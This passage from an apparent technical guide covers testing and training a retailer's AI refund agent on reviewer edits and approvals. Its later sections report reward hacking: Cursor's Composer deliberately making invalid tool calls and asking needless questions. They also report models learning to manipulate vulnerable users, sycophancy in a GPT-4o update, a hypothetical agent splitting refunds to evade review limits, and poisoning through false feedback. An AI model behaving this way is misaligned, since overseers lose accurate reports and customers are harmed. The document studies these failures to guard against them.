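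**Test cases should come from different customers and later dates than training cases.** If a customer wrote three times about the same lamps, a random split could put two of the messages in the training set and the third in the test set, which the model would then have practically seen. The test cases should be more recent because the agent will always be learning from past refunds and handling new ones. Cases used as examples in the agent's instructions count as training cases too.

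**The retailer should freeze the set and give it a version number.** When the returns policy changes, the retailer should issue a new version instead of altering the old one, then run the current agent on it to get a new baseline. If an AI model does the grading, that model has to stay fixed too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that upgrading a grader within the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. One version became unavailable midway through the study. Regrading the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, so regrading a small set of replies that people have already graded would give the retailer an easy check for such shifts.

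### Grading the lamp refund

The simplest test would compare the new version's reply with the text the reviewer approved, which was "We have refunded €200 for the lamp you are returning." Consider two possible replies:

- "We have refunded €400 for the lamp you are returning."
- "Thanks for sending one lamp back. Your €200 is on its way to your card."

Like edit distance, a text comparison would favour the first reply, which repeats the original error, over the second, which is correct.

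A rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, avoids this problem.

| Part of the test | Lamp refund |
|---|---|
| Input | The message, the order with no refund yet, and version 7 of the policy |
| Software checks | The proposal pays exactly €200 to the original card |
| A grader checks | The reply states €200, connects it to one lamp, and doesn't say the second lamp has been refunded |
| Acceptable variation | Greeting, length, word order, or an offer to refund the second lamp if it comes back too |
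| Known answers | The reviewer's version must pass, and the agent's original €400 version must fail |

Anthropic gives a similar example of a refund agent. Software checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, processed a refund of at most $100 and sent a confirmation, while an AI grader judges whether the reply explained the resolution clearly. A maximum works for testing a spending limit but not for the lamps example, because a test that accepted anything up to €200 would also pass a refund of €20.

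The retailer should let ordinary software check whatever it can, because AI graders don't always follow the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations while leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong, though probably not enough to explain such low rates. The retailer can run a similar test by changing "states €200" to "states €400" in a criterion and checking whether the verdict changes.

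Letting a model improve the rubric unsupervised is also risky. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a checklist initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Claude Opus revised it freely over several rounds, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mainly because the model kept adding demands for advice on fixing the problem. Tests written by a model didn't reveal this kind of fault. In a separate attempt to repair a poor checklist, the grader agreed with the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 model-written tests in every round, while human labels showed that the checklist still failed almost all the correct reports. The retailer should therefore test every rubric change on a batch of real replies that people have already judged good.

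Even with a sound rubric, someone has to read the failed responses to see why they failed. Min and colleagues found that 38.1% of the failed responses in their study showed the original bad behaviour, while 57.0% avoided it but fell short in some other way. If the new agent refunds €200 but forgets to mention the lamp, it has failed the case without repeating the overpayment. The retailer should count these two kinds of failure separately.

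An agent may also pass once by luck. An agent that gets the lamp refund right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row (0.9⁵). Anthropic recommends the stricter measure, passing every run, for agents that serve customers, who expect the same treatment every time.

Some failures call for testing the software around the model rather than the model itself. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) includes an incident in which an agent refunded an amount equal to the order's ID number. The test replays the model's recorded request, runs the new payment code on it and checks that the code refuses the refund. The payment code has to actually run, because a test that also replays the old payment result will fail even if the fix works.

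Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the safeguards in six such incidents. Their tests caught every change that would have let the recorded action through, but they couldn't detect 110 of the changes with those recordings because each recording contains only one input. For example, a test with a €50,000 request can't show whether a €5,000 limit works at €5,001. The researchers wrote the six simple incidents themselves and used simulated models, so the study shows that the method works but not how many real faults it would find.

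### Why counting the errors found gives the wrong rate

The retailer can't use a regression set to estimate what share of its refunds are wrong, and it can use the review records only if it allows for how it chose which refunds to check. Suppose that in one week the reviewers catch four agent errors among the 100 gated refunds, not counting good refunds they stopped by mistake. The 2% error rate assumed earlier would usually produce fewer. On Monday, someone carefully audits a random 90 of the 900 small refunds and finds one error.

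Adding these together gives five errors in 190 checked refunds, or 2.6%. That is too high an estimate for all refunds, because gated refunds make up more than half of the checked cases but only a tenth of the total, and they seem to go wrong more often. This is selection bias, which occurs when the way cases are chosen for checking is related to whether they are wrong.

The remedy is to weight each error by how many refunds it represents. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool in survey statistics since 1952, divides each result by the probability that the case was checked:

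error rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

Here N is the number of refunds, yᵢ is 1 if checked refund i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ is the chance that somebody would check it.

| Refunds | Checked | Errors found | Chance of a check | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 100 of 100 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Small | 90 of 900 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| All | 190 of 1,000 | 5 | | 14 |

The weighted estimate is 14 errors in 1,000 refunds, or 1.4%.

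It is still too low, because reviewers at the gate miss some errors. If they catch 60%, the four they caught imply about 6.7 (4 / 0.6). Adding the ten among the small refunds gives 16.7 errors, or about 1.7%. This correction is a simple case of the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use at Pinterest:

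true rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

As before, d is the detection rate and f is the share of good cases that the checker wrongly marks as bad. The retailer can set f to zero here because it has already removed the mistaken rejections. If it skipped that step, f would matter a lot. Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of items are truly bad, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the reported cases wrong. If the retailer's auditor wrongly faulted 1% of good small refunds, an audit of 90 would produce 0.9 false errors on average, almost as many as the one error the audit found. A second person should therefore confirm every audit finding before the retailer multiplies it by ten.

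Collecting more records doesn't remove selection bias. If the same week repeated itself for a year, the pooled figure would still be 2.6%, just calculated from more cases. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this with conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then calculated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the true value fell outside the stated 95% range far more than 5% of the time. They could detect the error because they had every rating, but a firm that has labels only for the cases somebody chose to check can't detect it from those labels.

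Complaints can't replace a random audit. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed user reports was only weakly related to the measured share of views that went to forbidden content.

### Choosing what to audit

A random audit can give some refunds a higher chance of selection than others. Pinterest draws a daily sample that favors widely seen and risky-looking items, then weights the results to correct for this. A small minimum sampling weight gives every item some chance of selection. The retailer could audit half of repeat refunds to the same customer and 8% of the rest. Each error found among the repeat refunds would then count as two errors, and each error found among the rest as 12.5.

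The retailer must record these chances when it draws the sample. It can't reconstruct them later if a team leader picked whatever looked odd.

When software decides which cases people see, it also helps to choose some at random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a model that predicts laboratory results and so influences which tests doctors order. The hospital then sees real results mainly for the patients the model flagged. In the simulations, randomizing some of the model's alerts and weighting the results recovered its true performance. If the retailer later uses the agent's confidence to decide which medium refunds need approval, it should still send people a few high-confidence ones, chosen at random.

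Approved refunds are worth auditing too, because the 60% detection rate comes from planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Carefully rechecking a random sample of approved medium and large refunds would directly measure what reviewers miss.

### How much a single audit finding can show

The estimate of 1.7% depends heavily on one small refund. If the auditor had drawn a different sample of 90, the estimate would have been 0.7% with no errors or 2.7% with two.

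The textbook formula for a margin of error fails with so few errors. For one error in 90, it gives a range from −1.1% to 3.3%, but an error rate can't be negative. For no errors, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations and found that they usually understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results.

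For one error in 90, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 6.0%, or between two and 54 errors among 900 small refunds. Even if the 6.7 errors at the gate were exactly right, the overall rate could be as low as 0.8% or as high as 6%. The detection rate matters much less, since changing it from 60% to 50% or 70% moves the overall estimate only to 1.8% or 1.6%.

If next Monday's audit finds no errors, the retailer still shouldn't announce that the agent has improved. If it combines ten weeks of audits and finds ten errors in 900 refunds, the range for the error rate on small refunds narrows to between 0.6% and 2.0%. This estimate assumes that the agent and the policy stayed the same throughout and that the errors are independent. If all ten came from one misread rule in one week, the uncertainty is much larger, and Bowyer and colleagues show that the standard adjustment for related cases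 is also unreliable in small samples.

An AI grader can make the error estimate from a human audit more precise. Suppose the grader checks all 900 small refunds and marks 18 as wrong, including two of the 90 that a person audited. The person found only one error in those 90, so the grader overcounted by one, which scales up to ten in 900. Subtracting ten from 18 gives a corrected estimate of eight errors. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the grader's average bias whatever the grader's quality, provided that the human sample is random. It narrows the estimate's range only if the grader's marks largely agree with people's. The correction in this example is very uncertain because the person found only one error.

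### How far to trust the labels

All of these calculations treat the human label as the truth. At Cisco, Viswanathan and colleagues asked experts to write down what customers were trying to achieve, and found that the statements didn't always match the source documents, the product or the company's guidelines. Agreement improved substantially after the team rewrote the statements to follow the guidelines and had them reviewed, although the study gives no figure. The team concluded that experts should check proposed answers linked to evidence, instead of being treated as an infallible source.

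That advice risks automation bias, so for refunds the second person should still calculate the amount first, then check the wording with the evidence beside it.

Replacing people with AI graders would lose some of the most useful information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested two models on problems from real conversations. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it had the user's comment and 70% without it, while the smaller model's rates were 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

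Those percentages are uncertain because another AI grader decided which answers were fixed, and it agreed poorly with people on the real conversations (0.24, where 0 is chance). Its agreement with people was much better (0.81) on answers into which the researchers had inserted known errors. In that test, the judge still chose the larger model's fixed answer only 54.6% of the time, apparently because style influenced its choice. This is another reason for the retailer to ask a grader whether the reply states €200 rather than which of two replies is better.

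Reviewers' criteria can change as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine people graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. The study was small and used much weaker models than today's, but better models won't necessarily remove the problem, because it comes from people working out what they want.

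The policy fixes the correct amount for the lamps, so that shouldn't drift in this way, but the criterion "Explains the refund clearly" probably will. One of the nine participants suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The retailer could do that, settle the wording, and then regrade those 20 so that all the labels follow the same standard. A new model may make new kinds of mistakes, which would justify adding criteria to the next version of the set.

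### Testing a correction before release

An evaluation set also helps check the corrections that reviewers suggest. *GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) describes a system for companies that turns plain-English questions into database queries. It relies on stored examples and written instructions about each company's terms, and experts improve both through their feedback.

In one example, an analyst asks for the best and worst performers among "our" sports organisations, and the system includes organisations the company doesn't own. The analyst points this out in a comment. The software proposes changes to two stored examples and one instruction, and the analyst can edit them, try them out and rerun the question until the answer is right. None of this affects other users yet. After the analyst submits the changes, the system tests them on a few "golden queries" chosen to show whether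 something else has broken. If the changes pass, a person still has to approve them before they go live. The system keeps a history of every change, so the company can return to an earlier version.

The design is sensible, but there is little evidence that it works. Maamari and colleagues name two measures of success, the number of suggested changes that experts accept as they are and the number they accept after more work, but report results for neither. On a public benchmark, removing the written instructions lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 50.0%, which shows that the instructions matter but not that experts' feedback improves them.

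At the retailer, the lamp edit might lead to a new instruction for the agent: "Refund only the items that the customer is sending back." The lamp case would now pass, but the agent would also refuse to refund a glass vase that arrived in pieces, which the retailer refunds in full and tells the customer to throw away. The retailer would miss this mistake if its regression set contained only overpayments. If the set also includes a broken vase, the retailer can catch the mistake before it affects a customer and add an exception.

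## Training a model on edits and approvals

The new instruction fixed the lamp error but made the agent too strict about broken vases. Instead of adding instructions, the retailer could show the agent past refunds as examples, or retrain the model on its reviewers' edits.

### Instructions, examples or weights

An instruction suits anything the retailer can state in a sentence, such as the new €15 return fee. Staff can read it, test it and delete it if it causes trouble. Instructions also take effect quickly. When OpenAI corrected a faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, whereas restoring the previous model began on Monday and took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A rule that must hold every time should still be enforced in the payment service.

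Some preferences are hard to write down. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues point out that users may not know all their preferences, and that these often depend on context. A reviewer may know how apologetic a reply about a late parcel should sound without being able to write a rule for it. Retrieved examples can help. Before the agent drafts a reply, software finds a few similar past cases and adds them to the prompt, with the versions that reviewers approved. Staff can remove a bad example as easily as an instruction. However, the agent may copy an old amount or follow an expired policy from an example, and the retailer has to remove other customers' details before adding past cases to the prompt.

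Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model can learn patterns that nobody has described from thousands of edits. But nobody can find and delete a single lesson in the weights, and training on refunds may change how the agent handles complaints. Training also needs a lot of data. Misra and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 records per task, while the retailer's reviewers produce only about 320 edits and rejections a year. Most of those are mistaken at the rates assumed earlier. The retailer should start with instructions and examples, and consider training only if the evaluation set shows that they aren't enough.

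### Three ways to train on an edit

A firm that does train a model on edits can use each edit as a text to imitate, as a comparison between two texts, or as a measure of how bad the draft was. In the formulas below, x is what the agent received, y is its draft, and y′ is the edited version. P(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would write y given x, and P₀(y | x) is the same probability for the original model.

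Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, makes the edited texts more probable:

maximise (1/n) Σ log P(y′ | x)

The model learns from the lamp edit to propose €200 and mention one lamp. Imitation works poorly when people only partly fix a draft, because the model copies the remaining faults. Misra and colleagues prove that if a user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal text, editing closes at least a share γ of the gap between the model's behaviour and the ideal. If γ is 0.3, up to 70% of the gap may remain, however many edits the firm collects. GitHub, which trains a model to suggest code edits, says that imitation can't explicitly teach a model what makes an edit bad.

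Preference learning also uses the rejected draft. The version that Misra and colleagues tested is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

maximise (1/n) Σ log σ(β · [log(P(y′ | x) / P₀(y′ | x)) − log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))])

The first ratio measures how much more probable the edited text has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the draft. Training rewards the model for raising the first relative to the second. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. For this to work, an edit only has to improve the draft. The method fails when the recorded pairs don't cover the choices the trained model will face. For example, learning that €200 is better than €400 for one returned lamp doesn't teach the model what to pay for a broken vase.

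The third method treats edit distance as a cost. The firm trains a separate model, f, to predict how much editing any draft would need, then trains the agent to write drafts with a low predicted cost:

minimise the average of f(x, y) + β · log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))

The second term again keeps the agent close to the original model. This method can need the least data when the cost follows a simple pattern, but f may be badly wrong for kinds of drafts that nobody has edited. The lamp correction also adds very little to the edit distance.

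The three methods treat an unedited draft differently. If a reviewer approves the €400 refund without reading it, y and y′ are identical. Imitation trains the model to repeat the error, and the cost method counts the draft as perfect. The two terms in the preference formula cancel, so the model learns nothing from the record, which is the safest of the three results. None of the methods filters out ungrounded edits, which taught models to invent details in the hospital experiments.

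### Combining the methods

Misra and colleagues combine the methods in two ways. Early ensembling adds the imitation and preference objectives together and trains one model on the sum. Late ensembling trains several models, tries them on live cases and gradually settles on the one whose drafts need the least editing. For each new case, it picks the model with the lowest value of:

average edit cost so far − α · √(log t / N)

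Here t is the number of cases so far, N is how many of them this model handled, and α sets how much the software experiments. The second term is larger for models that have handled few cases, so an unlucky start doesn't rule a model out.

The researchers tested this on summaries and emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and another language model simulated the user who edited them. This user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or emojis. A "strong" user enforced all of them in every edit, while a "weak" user enforced only some at a time. The table gives the average edit distance relative to draft length (lower is better) on 200 new cases that a strong user edited.

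| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation improved summaries much more when it learned from thorough edits than from partial ones. Preference learning did best on emails, but in one setting it made summaries worse than no training did. Preference learning and early ensembling also produced models that repeated text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed the repetition before measuring. The two ensembles were about equally robust, with the late one falling at most 0.159 short of the best method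 and the early one at most 0.161.

The users were simulated and edited to suit stylistic preferences, so the results don't show that any method would make refunds more accurate. The researchers also left out the cost method because it was hard to implement. In a real business, late ensembling also means that some customers get the worse models while the software determines which is best.

### Cursor's live training

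Cursor, the company behind the coding agent in the PocketOS case, trains its models on real users' reactions. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards.

The company began with Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

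Acceptance is a rough signal, though. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends longer than that reading a good suggestion would count as rejecting it.

In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can reach users as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs its evaluation sets. If it finds no significant regression, it releases the new version and starts again. Speed matters because the reactions should be to the model Cursor is about to adjust,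 not to an older one that behaves differently. Even then, the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches of data.

In a live comparison of versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error for these figures. The first two results are encouraging because they come from real work, but both depend on users noticing a fault.

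### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Cursor reports two cases with Composer.

In the first, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples. Cursor doesn't explain how it discovered the problem.

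In the second, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

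The zero reward for doing nothing was useful in Tab, where a programmer can easily carry on without a suggestion, but a Composer user who gets a question instead of an edit still has work to finish. A refund agent trained on approvals could also learn to ask questions instead of proposing refunds. If an approval earned 1, a rejection −1 and a question 0, the agent would earn more on average by questioning the customer whenever its chance of approval was below 50%. The retailer would see fewer rejections, but customers would wait longer for their money. The retailer would need to track how often the agent asks questions and how long each refund takes, as well as how many proposals reviewers reject.

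Needless questions can also arise without reward hacking. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated customer-service tasks, some of which required the model to ask for missing information. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection AI added two automatic graders to the reward, one penalising unnecessary content and the other penalising the model for withholding answers. The questions then became less frequent. Reflection AI weighted each penalty according to how often the grader's flags matched human labels.

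### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users trying to finish their work will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

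That condition is hard to meet because Cursor bases rewards on users' reactions, and users can react only to what they notice. They can easily notice a broken tool call or a pointless question, but they may miss a hidden defect in the code. In the coding study described earlier, participants often left a defect in the agent's code while feeling confident. Those edits would probably have persisted, and Cursor's measure would have counted them as successes. Cursor says it discovered even the needless questions through monitoring, and it doesn't mention complaints.

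Users sometimes approve of answers that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy. Severe cases of the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The study measured mostly potential harm, and people who leave ratings may not be typical, but it is direct evidence that potentially harmful conversations can receive more approval than average.

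A model may also learn to behave badly only with people who won't object. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. An average over all users would hardly show the manipulation. At the retailer, the agent shouldn't know which reviewer will see a proposal, since it could learn to be less careful with a reviewer who approves everything.

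Cursor's argument is therefore reasonable for faults that interrupt someone's work. It is much weaker for overpayments, which customers have little reason to report.

### When users prefer the wrong answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people when it should correct them. The detection benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) includes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, because the model pursues approval at the expense of accuracy.

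The best-known case is the ChatGPT update mentioned above, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

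Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. Within two days of the full release, early usage and other signals, including user feedback, made the sycophancy clear. Real use exposed the fault, as Cursor's argument predicts, but only after the full release and not in the small trial.

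Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can make such a tendency stronger. For light training, their result for any unwanted behaviour reduces to:

change in its frequency ≈ s · q(1 − q) · (R₁ − R₀)

Here, s is the strength of training, q is how often the original model shows the behaviour, R₁ is the average reward when it does, and R₀ is the average reward when it doesn't. If R₁ is higher, training makes the behaviour more common. The effect is small when the model already behaves this way almost never or almost always.

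The dining-set refund shows how this could happen at an approval gate. The correct refund was €3,800, but €5,000 matches the order and looks more normal. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the €5,000 proposals and 80% of the €3,800 ones, and the agent proposes €5,000 in 20% of such cases. With an approval worth 1 and s set to 1, training raises the frequency of overpayment by about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 1.6 percentage points. The increase comes from reviewers finding the wrong amount easier to approve, not from a bias towards overpaying.

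Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models, which predict human preferences, favour agreement with a user's mistake. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. This would require a reliable detector of such agreement, and they haven't tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

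They also suspect, but have not tested, that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that match their mistaken beliefs. A simpler reason for the retailer not to train on customers' ratings is that a customer owed €200 would probably rate a €400 refund higher.

Human preferences aren't the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across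 14 models. Training with an AI grader whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy raised it by about 3 points compared with criteria that played those values down. These findings don't contradict Shapira and colleagues, who deliberately used prompts with mistaken users, because a weak overall preference for agreement can still do harm in those cases.

### What ordinary conversations can teach a model

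Firms also try to learn from users' follow-up messages, such as "Great job!" or "That's not what I asked." Liu and colleagues found that praise is unreliable feedback. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. In one of the two collections of conversations, many users praised the model to encourage it to do harmful tasks.

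Software also has trouble recognising the feedback. Given whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini correctly sorted only 55% of users' messages into praise, complaint or neither. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones. Training on one set of conversations lowered Vicuna's score on complex questions from 26.0 to 21.3 but raised Mistral's score on short questions from 3.1 to 3.9.

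Other work is more hopeful. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the content of a complaint. Suppose a user asks for "yes" or "no" and the model replies with a full sentence containing "yes". After the user complains, the software calculates how probable each word of the reply would have been if the model had already seen the complaint. Training then discourages the words that the complaint makes less probable, but not the "yes". *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on a fixed collection of real conversations. A live system adds a difficulty, because each new version of the model changes the reactions that the next one learns from.

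### Feedback loops

When the retailer trains on approved refunds, the agent's own proposals become part of its training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes this loop in simplified form, treating each recorded outcome as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a stable signal that the model doesn't influence.

Applied to the lamps, the stable signal is the correct €200 and the prediction is the agent's €400. If reviewers correct a share d of the errors and approve the rest, the average amount in the records is:

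d · 200 + (1 − d) · 400

If an agent proposes €400 when the correct amount is €200, and reviewers catch and correct the error 60% of the time, the average approved amount is €280. If the agent learns this average and proposes it next time, the following rounds give €232 and €213, so the error soon nearly disappears. With a detection rate of 13.6%, the agent still proposes about €296 after five rounds. If reviewers approve everything, it keeps proposing €400, and the approval records make that amount look correct.

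This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors in every round, but a €13 error is harder to spot than a €200 one. Reviewers may also miss one type of error every time, such as an earlier payment that only the telephone team recorded. For that type, d is zero, so retraining never corrects it. The retailer needs a signal that the agent's proposals don't influence, such as the warehouse's count of returned lamps.

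The model's influence can also be stronger than in this example. If a video site predicts that people will watch a video for longer, it will display the video more prominently, and people then watch it for longer. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can keep retraining stable even then, as long as some stable signal exists. The resulting predictions are proportional to the stable signal, which is enough to rank videos but not to set refunds. With a 60% detection rate and a penalty of 0.5 in Hardt's formula, the agent would settle on a refund of €109 for a lamp that cost €200.

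The model can also change which cases people see. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes loops in which one group gradually disappears from the training data, often unnoticed until the system has been in use for some time. A refund agent rewarded for avoiding rejections might learn to split a €400 refund into ten payments of €40, each below the limit for human review. The retailer would then have fewer medium refunds to train on, and its rejection rate would look better. The payment service can prevent this by applying the limit to the total refunded on each order, and the random audit would still cover the small payments.

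Estimates of the agent's performance become less certain too. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that when a model helps select its own later training data, uncertainty carries over from one round to the next. More rounds of retraining therefore don't count as independent evidence. Reflection AI guards against a similar problem by collecting new human ratings every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts answered by its latest models. In the company's first attempt at this kind of training, the model's scores peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit the automatic reward.

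### Deliberately false feedback

Some people will give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and rating buttons, could change how a model trained on that user's feedback behaved for everyone. In the experiments, such feedback introduced false facts, made generated code less secure and planted plausible but false financial news.

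A fraudster would have a motive to teach a refund agent that a certain kind of claim is always valid. Keeping customers' ratings out of training removes the easiest way to do this. Reviewers are harder to impersonate, but one dishonest employee could still approve the same false claim many times. The retailer can limit how many training records come from any one reviewer or customer, and train on approvals for returned goods only after the warehouse has confirmed the returns.

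## Choosing between real and synthetic examples

Rushed approvals and deliberately false feedback can make records of real refunds unreliable. The retailer could avoid these problems by testing and training its agent on synthetic examples, which people write or a model generates. Synthetic examples also involve no real customers whose privacy needs protecting. However, they cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and an agent may behave differently in an invented case than in a real one. For testing, the main alternative is replay, which means running a new model on recorded real cases to see what it would have done.

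### OpenAI's replay study

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replaying past conversations could predict how OpenAI's models would behave after release. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model replace the old model's answer. AI graders then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The share of bad answers was the forecast. After the release, the researchers checked the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

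The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the software and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The published forecasts were therefore made after the release, but without knowledge of the results. The researchers made the forecasts for two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in hindsight.

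They compared replay with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's usual set of difficult real prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. In the table, a large change is a rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Forecast | Replay | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of 13 large changes | 12 right (92%) | Difficult prompts: 7 right (54%) |
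| Direction of all 27 comparable changes | 20 right (74%) | Difficult prompts: 16 right (59%) |
| GPT-5.4's rates for nine kinds of forbidden content | Better for 6 | Difficult prompts: better for 3 |
| GPT-5.4's rates for all 20 behaviours | Better for 11 | Previous model's rates: better for 9 |

The 92% is a good result, but it comes from a small sample of 13 large changes. Only four of them involve GPT-5.4. Replay predicted all four correctly, while the difficult prompts predicted two of them. All 13 concern forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, because the difficult prompts don't cover misbehaviour such as lying about tools. Across all 20 behaviours, replay predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

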